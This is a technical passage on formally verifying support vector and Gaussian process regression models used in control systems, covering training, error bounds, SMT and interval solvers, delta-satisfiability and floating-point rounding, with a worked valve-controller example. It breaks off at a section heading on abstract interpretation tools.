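# Formal verification of machine-learned regression models used in control systems

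## Regression models inside control loops, and what can be proved about them

A control system, such as a refrigerator thermostat, cruise control or drone autopilot, measures a physical process and acts on it so that it behaves as the operator wants. Engineers call the process the plant, and they call the rule that turns measurements into actions the control law or controller. In a feedback loop, sensors measure the plant, the controller computes an action, a valve or motor carries it out, and the sensors measure the plant's response, which starts the next cycle. The controller and plant together form the closed loop. An error in one cycle can die out or build up over later cycles, because each action changes the measurements used to compute the next one.

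Some control systems contain a regression model, a function fitted to data that returns a number such as a valve position or a predicted speed. Formally verifying such a model means proving, usually with software, that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a given region. Two common types of regression, support vector regression (SVR) and Gaussian process regression (GPR), predict by comparing a new input with stored training points.

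Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from a physical model of the plant. Lederer's *Gaussian Processes in Control* (2023) lists systems for which physics alone does not give an accurate model: exoskeletons with elastic joints attached to a patient, drones in aggressive manoeuvres, and cars near the limit of tyre grip. These systems produce data whenever they run, and regression can recover the missing part of the model from those data.

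### Places for a learned model in the loop

The regression model can be the controller itself, taking in sensor readings and returning a motor torque or a valve position. Its training data may come from a skilled operator, or from a controller that works well but computes slowly. Model predictive control (MPC) is often slow because at every time step it solves an optimisation problem over a future horizon, applies the first action of the solution and starts again. A regression model fitted to the MPC controller's outputs replaces each optimisation with a single function evaluation. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, mention approximating MPC laws as one use of Gaussian process regression.

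A model can also replace a sensor. The temperature of a spinning rotor is hard to measure in a production motor, but a test bench can record it alongside current, speed and coolant temperature. A model fitted to those records then estimates the rotor temperature in motors that lack a rotor temperature sensor. The controller uses the estimate like any other reading, so an error in the estimate directly affects the control action.

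Much of the control literature on GPR is about modelling the plant. *Kernel methods and Gaussian processes for system identification and control* (Carè, Carli and colleagues, 2023) describes the common approach, which is to learn a model from input-output data, with bounds on its uncertainty, and then design a controller that still performs under that uncertainty. Often the nominal model comes from physics, and regression is used only to learn the difference between that model and the recorded behaviour.

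Rasmussen and Williams (2006) work through a case of this kind in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The model takes the position, velocity and acceleration of each of a robot arm's seven joints (21 inputs) and returns the torque that one joint needs for a planned movement. A feedback controller corrects the model's errors. The arm is hydraulic, light and compliant, so it violates the assumptions of rigid-body physics. On 4,449 test points, the squared error of Gaussian process regression was 1.1% of the variance of the torque, against 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for the rigid-body model. The comparison probably understates how well the rigid-body model can do, because its parameters came from a larger dataset, and refitting them to the training set might well have put it ahead of linear regression.

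Finally, a model can replace a lookup table, such as those engine controllers use to store settings for each combination of speed, load and other conditions. These tables grow quickly with the number of inputs, and a table with five inputs and 20 grid values for each has 3.2 million entries. A regression formula with a few hundred terms may reproduce such a table closely enough in far less memory.

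### How support vector regression is trained

Training data for either method consist of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is a vector of inputs and yᵢ the number observed there. Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, start with linear functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where ⟨w, x⟩ is a dot product. SVR looks for the flattest such function, the one with the smallest ‖w‖, that stays within a tolerance ε of every observation. Sometimes no function does so. The method therefore lets observations fall outside the tolerance at a price:

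minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ (ξᵢ⁺ + ξᵢ⁻)

subject to yᵢ − f(xᵢ) ≤ ε + ξᵢ⁺, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ≤ ε + ξᵢ⁻, and ξᵢ⁺, ξᵢ⁻ ≥ 0.

A tube of half-width ε surrounds the graph of f. The variable ξᵢ⁺ is the distance by which observation i lies above the tube, and ξᵢ⁻ is the distance by which it lies below. Errors inside the tube carry no penalty, and errors outside it carry a penalty of C per unit of excess. A larger C favours a closer fit to the data over a flatter function.

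If the observations are −1 at x = −1, 0.1 at x = 0, and 1 at x = 1, then the solution with ε = 0.2 and a large C is f(x) = 0.8x. A line through the outer two points would have slope 1, but the tolerance allows a flatter one that misses each of them by exactly 0.2. The middle point is off by only 0.1, which is within the tolerance, so deleting it would not change the solution.

Software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. An observation has one multiplier αᵢ⁺ for the upper edge of the tube and one αᵢ⁻ for the lower edge:

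maximise −½ Σᵢⱼ (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻)(αⱼ⁺ − αⱼ⁻)⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ − ε Σᵢ (αᵢ⁺ + αᵢ⁻) + Σᵢ yᵢ(αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻)

subject to Σᵢ (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻) = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ⁺, αᵢ⁻ ≤ C.

The weights follow from the multipliers as w = Σᵢ (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻) xᵢ. At the optimum, each multiplier times the slack in its constraint must equal zero. An observation strictly inside the tube has slack at both edges, so both its multipliers are zero and it contributes nothing to the sum. The observations that do contribute are the support vectors. Those outside the tube have a multiplier equal to C, and those exactly on its edge can have any value from 0 to C. In the example, the outer points get coefficients 0.4 and −0.4 and the middle one gets 0. Lowering C to 0.1 caps the coefficients at 0.1 in magnitude, and the slope falls to 0.2.

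The inputs enter the dual only through dot products, and this is what makes nonlinear models affordable. To fit a quadratic function one could compute all squares and products of the inputs and run the linear method on them. For a 28 by 28 pixel image and terms of degree 7, however, Smola and Schölkopf count about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ such features. A kernel k(x, x′) returns the dot product of two feature vectors without building either. The most common choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2s²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. With a kernel in place of the dot product, the trained model is

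f(x) = Σᵢ (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻) k(xᵢ, x) + b.

The number of terms in a support vector regression model depends on the number of support vectors, not the number of inputs. This matters for verification because a proof tool has to handle every term. Steinwart and Christmann derive lower and upper bounds on the number of support vectors and discuss how ε trades sparsity against accuracy. A larger ε widens the tube, which tends to leave fewer terms and a coarser fit.

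The tolerance ε is not a guaranteed bound on the model's error. Training penalizes errors above ε but still allows them, and even a function that meets the tolerance at all n training points may be far off between them.

### How Gaussian process regression is trained

Gaussian process regression (GPR) starts with a prior probability distribution over functions. This prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior usually has mean zero, and the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is given by a kernel k(x, x′). A Gaussian kernel encodes the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Each observation yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σₙ².

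Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, which is again a Gaussian process. Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) for the column of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, and y for the column of observations. The posterior mean and variance at x are then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

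The mean is the prediction, and σ(x) is the standard deviation that GPR returns with it. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data.

With a single observation, the formulas reduce to arithmetic. Suppose y = 1 at x = 0, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel is Gaussian with width 1. At x = 0, the mean is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the standard deviation is 0.30. At x = 1, the kernel value is 0.61, the mean is 0.55, and the standard deviation is 0.82. At x = 3, the model has nearly returned to its prior, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.00.

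The variance formula does not contain the observations y, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, σ(x) depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. Readings that contradict the model therefore leave the stated uncertainty unchanged unless the kernel parameters (hyperparameters) are refitted to them.

For a Gaussian kernel these are the length-scale ℓ (the width s above), a factor σ_f² that sets the overall size of the function's variation, and the noise variance. Engineers usually choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the prior and the noise model together assign to the observed outputs. Its logarithm is

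log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σₙ²I| − (n/2) log 2π,

where X stands for the training inputs. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, reads the expression as a data fit plus a complexity penalty. The first term rewards agreement with the observations, and the determinant in the second penalises priors flexible enough to fit almost anything.

*Regression* shows how much the fit depends on this step. The chapter generates data from a process with length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fits the same points with the wrong length-scales. At ℓ = 0.3 the estimated noise collapses to 0.00005, and the fitted function swings sharply to account for two nearby, slightly different observations. At ℓ = 3 the estimated noise rises to 0.89, and the fit attributes most of the variation to measurement error. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher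 at the correct values in this case. However, Scampicchio and colleagues point out that maximizing it is a non-convex problem, and that gradient methods can stop at a local optimum or give different answers from different starting points. The SVR dual, by contrast, is convex once the user has fixed ε, C and the kernel.

Computation is the other practical limit. With n training points, factorising K + σₙ²I takes about n³/6 operations, and each later variance prediction takes about n²/2. The robot arm has 44,484 training points, so the matrix would have almost two billion entries. The textbook result uses an approximation built on 4,096 of those points.

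### The common form, and the missing standard deviation

The GPR mean is a weighted sum of kernel values between the new input x and the stored training points, Σᵢ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with weights c = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y. The SVR prediction has the same form, with cᵢ = αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻ and an added constant b. A tool that can bound a sum of Gaussian kernels over a region, or translate such a sum into logic, can therefore handle either model.

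The resemblance comes from the two training problems. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the RKHS norm ‖f‖ measures how complex a function in that space is. Rasmussen and Williams show that the GPR mean minimises ½‖f‖² plus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σₙ². SVR minimises ½‖f‖² plus C times the sum of the amounts by which errors exceed ε. By the representer theorem, the minimiser of such a problem is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes similar equivalences beyond regression, in numerical integration and tests of statistical dependence.

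A GPR model usually has more terms than an SVR model. The squared error penalizes every deviation, however small, so GPR generally gives every training point a nonzero coefficient, whereas SVR drops the points inside the tube. A GPR model fitted to a few thousand points therefore gives a proof tool a much longer formula to handle than an SVR model with a hundred support vectors.

Only GPR returns a standard deviation. SVR belongs to the optimisation view of kernel regression, which, as Scampicchio and colleagues note, yields an estimate with no built-in description of uncertainty. An error bound for an SVR model must therefore be obtained separately. Properties that involve the GPR standard deviation are much harder to verify than properties of the mean, because the expression for σ²(x) contains n² products of kernel values.

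### Property, error and closed loop

A proof about a learned model can concern the fitted formula, its error relative to the true function, or the behaviour of the control system that uses it, and each requires different evidence. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) address all three in one example in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*. Their plant has a known linear part and one unknown curve φ, which they learn from noisy samples by Gaussian process regression (GPR).

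Fiedler and colleagues draw a band around the GPR mean, μ(x) ± βσ(x), and look for two straight lines through the origin that enclose the band over an interval. Whether a given pair of lines encloses it is a property of the model that depends only on the formulas for μ and σ and on the number β. A solver could therefore check it without further data or any reference to the physical plant.

The formula does not contain the true function φ, so it cannot show how far the model is from φ. Fiedler and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, φ lies inside the band at all inputs at once. The proof assumes that the measurement errors are independent with thin tails and that the RKHS norm of φ is below a known number B, which enters the formula for β. If an engineer sets B too low, the band will be too narrow, and nothing in the calculation will reveal it. Earlier work in robust control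 often set such quantities by rule of thumb and, according to Fiedler and colleagues, lost its guarantees as a result.

It matters that the bound holds at all inputs at once, because a controller visits many inputs and one bad miss can be enough to cause a failure. A band that contains the truth with 95% probability at each single input may still be almost certain to miss it somewhere. If the errors at 100 inputs were independent, the chance of no miss would be about 0.6%. Lederer therefore defines an error bound as one that holds jointly over the whole region with a given probability.

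To make the closed loop safe, Fiedler and colleagues design a controller that keeps it stable for every curve between the two lines. If the true curve lies between them, the real loop is stable. The stability guarantee therefore holds with probability 1 − δ, provided that the assumptions behind the band hold and the linear part of the model is right. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Zeilinger, 2025) instead draws a finite number of possible plants from the GPR posterior and uses them to enclose the states that the real plant can reach. An MPC scheme built on that enclosure keeps the loop safe and stable with high probability, and the paper illustrates it with two numerical examples.

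Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A controller that provably never commands a valve beyond its limits may still open and close it in growing oscillations. A loop can also be safe with a poor model, as in the robot arm, where feedback corrects errors in the predicted torque.

The "true function" also depends on the model's place in the loop. For an estimator, it is the physical quantity, and for a plant model, it is the plant's behaviour. Both are known only through measurements. For a model that replaces a lookup table, it is the table, which an engineer can compare with the model entry by entry. For a controller that imitates MPC, it is the MPC law, which can be computed at any chosen state. A controller fitted to an operator's habits may have no exact reference function, in which case only the property and the closed loop can be verified.

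### Why sampled tests do not settle a claim about all inputs

Suppose the property is that the output stays below 5 for every x between 0 and 1, and the model is a kernel sum with a constant of 4.5 and one Gaussian term of height 1 and width 0.001, centred at x = 0.505. At 101 evenly spaced test inputs, the output is within 0.00001 of 4.5, so the model passes the test. But its true maximum is 5.5, which violates the property. Fits with a length-scale that is too short can produce spikes of this kind.

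A finer grid helps only if there is a limit on how much the function can change between grid points. Fiedler and colleagues note that a grid check is rigorous for Lipschitz continuous functions, whose slope never exceeds a known number L. With spacing h, every input lies within h/2 of a grid point, so the true maximum is at most the largest value on the grid plus Lh/2. In the example, L is about 607, so the 101 tests prove only that the maximum is at most about 7.5. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing ten values for each of the robot arm's 21 inputs would require 10²¹ tests.

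Random testing gives a statistical bound instead of a proof. If 10,000 independent random inputs all pass, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way would fail. But inputs in a closed loop are not drawn that way, and feedback can drive the plant into the small region where the model is wrong and keep it there.

### SMT solvers, soundness and completeness

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. To prove that f(x) < 5 on the interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, an engineer uses the solver to look for an x in the interval where f(x) ≥ 5. If such an x exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by evaluating the model there. If none exists, the property holds for the whole interval. Internally, a logical search picks a combination of conditions to make true, and an arithmetic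 routine tests whether they can hold together. Each conflict rules out many combinations at once, so the solver does not have to try every one. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2020) cites the solvers Z3, MathSAT5 and dReal, the last of which targets nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. This guarantee covers only the mathematical description that the method analyzes. If a solver reasons with exact real numbers but the controller's processor rounds every intermediate result, a property that the solver proves by a tiny margin may fail on the processor. Soundness alone also doesn't make a method useful, since a program that always answered "don't know" would be sound.

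A verification method is complete if it proves every true property it is given. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. For example, take a Gaussian kernel of width 1 centred at 0 and subtract another of the same width centred at 0.1. For x between 0 and 1, the difference never exceeds 0.005. Bounding each kernel separately gives at most 1 for the first and at least 0.667 for the second, so the bound on the difference is 0.333, which is too loose to prove that the difference stays below 0.1. Cutting the interval into ten equal pieces and bounding each one lowers the bound to 0.005, which is enough. This technique, called branch and bound, will eventually prove any property of such continuous functions that holds with some margin, though the number of pieces can grow beyond what a computer can process.

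Exact completeness is harder to get for these models. Alfred Tarski showed that a general decision procedure exists for polynomial arithmetic over the reals, but the exponential in a Gaussian kernel falls outside it. The solver dReal can handle such functions by giving up some exactness. It reports either that the formula has no solution, which proves the property, or that the formula is delta-satisfiable, which means that a version loosened by a small amount delta has a solution, though the exact formula may not. In the second case, the engineer can evaluate the model at the point dReal returns or repeat the run with a smaller delta. If a run hits its time limit, the property remains undecided.

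## A small support vector controller checked with an SMT solver

The following controller is a constructed example, small enough to check on a pocket calculator. It reads one scaled sensor value x between 0 and 4 and returns a correction to a valve position:

f(x) = 2·exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x−3)²) + 0.5

This has the form of a support vector regression model with support vectors at x = 1 and x = 3, coefficients 2 and −1, a constant of 0.5 and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.71. Training would force the coefficients to sum to zero, but the example ignores that condition, which makes no difference to a solver. The output has a maximum of about 2.48 near x = 1 and a minimum of about −0.468 near x = 3.06.

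Suppose the valve cannot carry out a correction below −0.48, so the engineer wants to prove that f(x) ≥ −0.48 for every x from 0 to 4. The property holds with a margin of about 0.012.

### The negated formula and the answers to it

The solver receives the negation of the property:

0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and 2·exp(−(x−1)²) − exp(−(x−3)²) + 0.5 < −0.48

In the text format that dReal reads, the same query looks like this:

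```
(declare-fun x () Real)
(assert (and (<= 0 x) (<= x 4)))
(assert (< (+ (* 2 (exp (- (^ (- x 1) 2))))
              (- (exp (- (^ (- x 3) 2))))
              0.5)
           (- 0.48)))
(check-sat)
```

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", it also gives a counterexample. With the limit raised from −0.48 to −0.46, for example, a solver can return x = 3, where f(3) = 2·exp(−4) − 0.5 ≈ −0.463. Every input between about 2.98 and 3.14 violates the tighter limit, so the engineer would have to refit the model or clip its output.

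A query for a real controller must also include the software's other steps besides the kernel sum, such as scaling the raw sensor readings, clipping the output and switching between operating modes. Each branch in the code becomes a logical condition in the formula. An SMT solver can handle these conditions and the arithmetic together, whereas a program that only bounds functions needs a separate run for every combination of branches.

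### Proving the property with intervals

A solver cannot test every real number between 0 and 4, so some solvers compute with intervals. For x in [0, 4], both (x−1)² and (x−3)² lie between 0 and 9, so both exponentials lie between 0.0001234 and 1. The lowest output consistent with these ranges is 2 × 0.0001234 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.4998. This is below −0.48, so a single pass over the whole range fails to prove the property. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest value of one exponential, at x = 4, with the largest value of the other, at x = 3.

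Branch and bound reduces this mismatch. Cutting the range into four cells is enough here, and only those just above x = 3 have to be as narrow as 0.1:

| Cell | Smallest 2·exp(−(x−1)²) | Largest exp(−(x−3)²) | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.0366 | 1.0000 | −0.4634 |
| 3 to 3.1 | 0.0243 | 1.0000 | −0.4757 |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.0158 | 0.9900 | −0.4742 |
| 3.2 to 4 | 0.0002 | 0.9608 | −0.4605 |

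The cells cover the whole range and every bound is above −0.48, so the property holds at every input. A program can find suitable cells without being given the location of the minimum, by halving each cell whose bound does not prove the property. On this example it finishes after five splits, with six cells.

These bounds depend on how an engineer writes the formula. If the query contains (x−3)·(x−3) instead of a square, plain interval multiplication treats the factors as unrelated numbers between −3 and 1. Their product then ranges from −3 to 9, the computed upper bound on the exponential rises to exp(3), or about 20, and the lower bound on f over the whole range drops from −0.5 to −19.6.

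Interval solvers can also work backwards from the output condition to the input, which here requires no splitting. For f(x) to fall below −0.48, exp(−(x−3)²) would have to exceed 0.98 plus twice the other exponential. That sum is at least 0.9802 over the full input range, so x would have to lie between 2.859 and 3.141. On this narrower range, twice the other exponential is at least 0.0204, so exp(−(x−3)²) would have to exceed 1.0004. It can never exceed 1, so no violating input exists.

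### Which solvers suit which kernel

The kernel determines what kind of arithmetic the solver needs. A polynomial kernel such as (xᵢx + 1)² needs only addition and multiplication. Replacing the Gaussian kernel in the example with this one gives 2(x+1)² − (3x+1)² + 0.5, which simplifies to −7x² − 2x + 1.5. A hundred support vectors would also reduce to a single quadratic. The number of terms grows with the number of inputs and the degree, but not with the size of the training set. Seven inputs and degree 3 give at most 120 terms.

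Z3, cvc5 and Yices all handle polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers. Most complete procedures for it are based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the input space into regions where each polynomial keeps the same sign. The answer is exact, but the worst case requires a very large amount of computation.

A Gaussian kernel needs the exponential function. A complete decision procedure for real arithmetic with the exponential is known only if we assume Schanuel's conjecture in number theory (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026, *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*). Practical solvers therefore approximate the exponential in ways that keep their proofs sound.

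dReal and iSAT3 use the interval method. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain how iSAT3 does so. It breaks a formula into elementary steps, such as h₁ = x − 3, h₂ = h₁² and h₃ = exp(−h₂), and gives each intermediate variable an interval. It then uses every step in all directions to shrink the intervals, and splits one when progress stops. It rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so that no solution can fall outside. When the intervals become too small to split further, iSAT3 may return a "candidate solution", a small box in which each step can hold separately, with no guarantee that a single point satisfies them all.

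MathSAT and cvc5 instead refine linear approximations. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) describes this method, which was developed for MathSAT. The solver starts by assuming only a few basic facts about exp, such as exp(t) > 0. It solves this simpler problem and checks the proposed solution against the true exponential. If the proposed value is too low, the solver adds a tangent line as a lower bound. For example, the tangent at t = −4 gives exp(t) ≥ 0.0183·(t + 5) for every t. If the value is too high, the solver adds a secant, a straight line through two points of the curve, which bounds the exponential from above between those points. The secant through t = −1 and t = 0 gives exp(t) ≤ 1 + 0.632t between them. The solver repeats these steps until the simplified formula has no solution, which proves that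 the original has none, or until it can show that the original has a solution.

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues replace the straight lines with curves. Their extension of Yices bounds the exponential from below with Taylor polynomials and from above with ratios of polynomials, and the solver's exact polynomial procedure handles the rest.

Researchers have rarely applied these solvers to kernel models. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) found only one verification method for support vector machines. That method uses abstract interpretation to propagate sets of inputs through the kernel and does not use an SMT solver.

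### Delta-satisfiability

In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) define the problem that dReal answers with either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable". Every variable must have a bounded range, and the user chooses delta. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) loosens the inequality t > 0 to t > −δ, so in the example f(x) < −0.48 becomes f(x) < −0.48 + δ. Gao and colleagues prove that a program can always solve this problem for formulas with exponentials and sines, even though the exact problem is undecidable once sines are allowed.

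The example shows why a delta-satisfiable answer is inconclusive. With δ = 0.02, the loosened condition is f(x) < −0.46, which some inputs satisfy. dReal may therefore report delta-satisfiable even though the property is true. It may also report unsatisfiable, because the definition allows either answer when both are correct. With δ = 0.001, the loosened condition is f(x) < −0.479. No input satisfies it, so "unsatisfiable" is the only correct answer.

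dReal gives no plain "satisfiable" answer, so it reports even a real violation as delta-satisfiable. For the limit of −0.46, evaluating the model at a returned point near x = 3 gives −0.463 and confirms the violation. For a limit of −0.468 and δ = 0.001, dReal may return x = 3.06, where the output is −0.4677. This point respects the limit, so the engineer has neither a proof nor a counterexample. Here a delta of 0.0001 would settle the matter, because the true margin is 0.0003.

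Gao and colleagues defend the weaker answer by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is persuasive when delta represents a physical disturbance, such as a slightly inaccurate valve, but less so when the property inherently has no margin. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f decreases from x = 1 to x = 3, which it does. The direct query is for two inputs x < x′ in that range with f(x) < f(x′), and its weakened form allows f(x) < f(x′) + δ. Any two inputs that are close enough together satisfy the weakened form, however small delta is. The engineer should query the slope instead. The slope is at most −0.073 on this range, so a query for a slope of zero or more remains unsatisfiable after weakening, for any delta below 0.073.

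Solver comparisons also show that a delta-satisfiable result is weak evidence of a violation. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues ran dReal on 2,512 formulas with a delta of 0.001. It returned unsatisfiable for 643 and delta-satisfiable for 558, but their own solver proved that 226 of those 558 have no solution. Reducing delta to 10⁻⁹ barely changed dReal's results. Cimatti and colleagues earlier found that dReal often returned delta-satisfiable while printing an error that it had reached its numerical precision limit, and they advised reading such results as "maybe".

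### How the cost grows with data and inputs

With a Gaussian kernel, each support vector in an SVR model adds one exponential to the query, as does each training point in the mean of a GPR model. Each exponential contains a squared distance, which is a sum with one squared term per input variable.

Written out as a sum, the GPR variance is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, x) k(xⱼ, x), where M = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹.

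With 1,000 training points, the double sum contains a million products. Since M is symmetric, the pairs (i, j) and (j, i) give the same term, which leaves 500,500 distinct products. An encoding can introduce a variable for each kernel value, so the formula contains only 1,000 exponentials, but the products remain. If a property involves the standard deviation, the encoding can avoid a square root by adding a variable s with s ≥ 0 and s² = σ²(x).

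These products are also hard to bound, because large terms nearly cancel. Take just two training points, at 0 and 0.1, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The variance is then

σ²(x) = 1 − 33.61k₁² − 33.61k₂² + 66.22k₁k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the kernel values between x and the two points. For x between 0 and 0.1, the true variance lies between 0.0050 and 0.0066. One interval pass over the same range gives bounds of −0.66 and 0.67, which are useless for any practical property. Methods that bound a Gaussian process as a whole avoid much of this loss.

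The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of grid points does in testing. If each input ranges from 0 to 4 and every cell is 0.1 wide, one input gives 40 cells, two give 1,600 and six give about 4.1 billion. Adaptive splitting needs far fewer cells where the property holds by a wide margin, as in the example, which needed only six. But when the output stays close to its limit over a large region, the solver has to divide that region finely along every input that affects the output.

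To prove that the delta problem is decidable, Gao and colleagues use a uniform grid with points so close together that the function changes by less than δ/4 between neighbours. For the example, a delta of 0.001 requires tens of thousands of points, and a second input with a similar slope would raise the number above a billion. Practical solvers split and shrink intervals instead.

### What solver experiments have measured

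Most published experiments with SMT solvers and learned controllers concern neural networks, whose activation functions often contain exponentials too. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 to check a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They combined the network's formula with equations for the cart and pole, and asked which states the system could reach after a given number of 20-millisecond steps. Each step required more than 400 constraints. On a simple property, iSAT3 took 2 seconds for one step, 95 seconds for two and 660 seconds for three. Four steps exceeded the 900-second limit, so the longest proof covered 60 milliseconds of motion.

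Scheibler and colleagues then added routines to the solver that computed interval bounds for the whole network and for the whole physical step, so it no longer had to track hundreds of intermediate variables. It now handled 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, in 75 seconds. Rounding outward at every operation widened the intervals, so the 500-step run needed 1,024 bits of precision. For a more demanding property, the longest case they reported was ten steps, which took under two seconds. A solver could treat a kernel sum the same way, as one operation with its own bounding routine instead of a thousand separate exponentials.

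A comparison from 2023 tested solvers without such additions. The networks had nine inputs and predicted two stator temperatures and the torque of an electric motor, from 185 hours of test-bench recordings. Each query asked whether a small change in the inputs could move an output by more than a set amount, and each solver had one hour per query. On 30 queries about networks with piecewise linear activations, MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices2 each solved between 26 and 29. Another 60 queries involved activations built from exponentials, which only MathSAT and cvc5 could read. cvc5 solved none, and MathSAT was reliable only on the smallest networks, with one layer of 16 neurons or two layers of 16 and 8. The comparison did not include dReal or iSAT3. It is also only a rough guide to kernel models, because layers of neurons nest exponentials inside one another and a Gaussian kernel sum does not.

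Solvers have improved since then. The 2,512 formulas that Gallego-Hernández and colleagues used in 2026 come from Cimatti and colleagues, who drew them from system verification, mathematical theorems and dReal's own test set. In 2018, MathSAT solved 906 of them within 1,000 seconds each. The new extension of Yices solved 1,055, finding 101 satisfiable and 954 unsatisfiable, and reported another 230 as delta-satisfiable. Across its two modes, it settled 218 formulas that none of MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal had settled. By the end of the time limit, MathSAT had found only 44 fewer unsatisfiable formulas than the Yices extension, and Gallego-Hernández and colleagues suggest that MathSAT's simpler linear bounds may scale better. More than half of the formulas still had no definite answer.

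*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares how well solvers handle polynomial and other formulas on control problems. In this system, a language model proposes functions meant to prove that a control system is stable or safe, and solvers check the conditions those functions must meet. With a limit of 900 seconds per condition, Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal together proved all 41 polynomial cases but only 18 of the 40 others. Of these 59 successes, 58 came within 30 seconds per condition, so the extra time barely helped. Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, proved the remaining cases. The test included only cases that the combined system had already proved, so the solvers' success rate on arbitrary problems would be lower.

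In one of their examples, none of the four solvers could check a condition that contained a cosine and had variables without finite bounds. Z3 and Yices could not process the cosine, dReal requires finite bounds, and cvc5 ran out of time. A controller with a known sensor range, like the one in the valve example, at least meets dReal's requirement.

### From real numbers to the code that runs

A proof over exact real numbers ignores the processor's rounding. How much that matters depends on the coefficients and the property's margin. If the software's exponential is wrong by at most e, a kernel sum is wrong by at most e times the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes, plus small errors from the additions. In the valve example the magnitudes sum to 3 and the margin is 0.0123, so the property still holds if the exponential is wrong by up to 0.0041. Standard double-precision arithmetic is accurate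 to about 10⁻¹⁶, well within this bound. A microcontroller that looks up exponentials in a coarse table, with errors of up to 0.005, could produce an output of −0.483 and violate the limit.

Larger coefficients amplify rounding error. If the training constant C is 1,000 and the model has a hundred support vectors, the coefficients' magnitudes can sum to 100,000. A single-precision rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in each exponential could then shift the output by 0.006.

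The simplest remedy is to prove a stricter property. If code analysis shows that the total numerical error is at most 0.005, the engineer can use the solver to prove f(x) ≥ −0.475 over the real numbers, which guarantees that the rounded output is at least −0.48. The query should use the coefficients exactly as the controller stores them, because exporting the model with four decimal places gives a slightly different function.

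Some solvers can also reason about floating-point operations bit by bit. They must then analyse the exponential as a short program of additions, multiplications and roundings. In *parSAT* (2025), Bitwuzla, a solver specialised in bit-level and floating-point arithmetic, decided 12 of 13 queries about floating-point implementations of the exponential and the logarithm. cvc5 and MathSAT each decided five and ran out of time on the other eight, and Z3 decided none. In *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026), Bitwuzla again did better than cvc5, and cvc5 better than Z3, on the proof tasks that Bitwuzla could process. But Bitwuzla stopped with errors on more than 1,200 others, and cvc5 solved more tasks overall. Since a single exponential is already hard to analyse this way, a bit-exact proof for a model with hundreds of them looks infeasible for these general-purpose solvers.

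*SMT-based Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded Control Software* describes a tool that translates the controller's C code into a formula over the real numbers. The tool adds an unknown error, within limits set by the user, to every sensed value and every command, and lets each control cycle start late by an unknown amount. The formula covers a fixed number of cycles and includes the equations of the plant. The SMT solver dReal then searches it for an unsafe state. Of seven benchmark systems, dReal proved four safe for 23 to 200 cycles and returned delta-satisfiable for the other three. In one of those three, a thermostat, the temperature fell below the safe limit of 52°F when control cycles could start as much as 0.1 seconds late. Verifying the control formula alone would have missed this fault because it was caused by the timing.

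## Support vector models checked by abstract interpretation: SAVer and CAISAR

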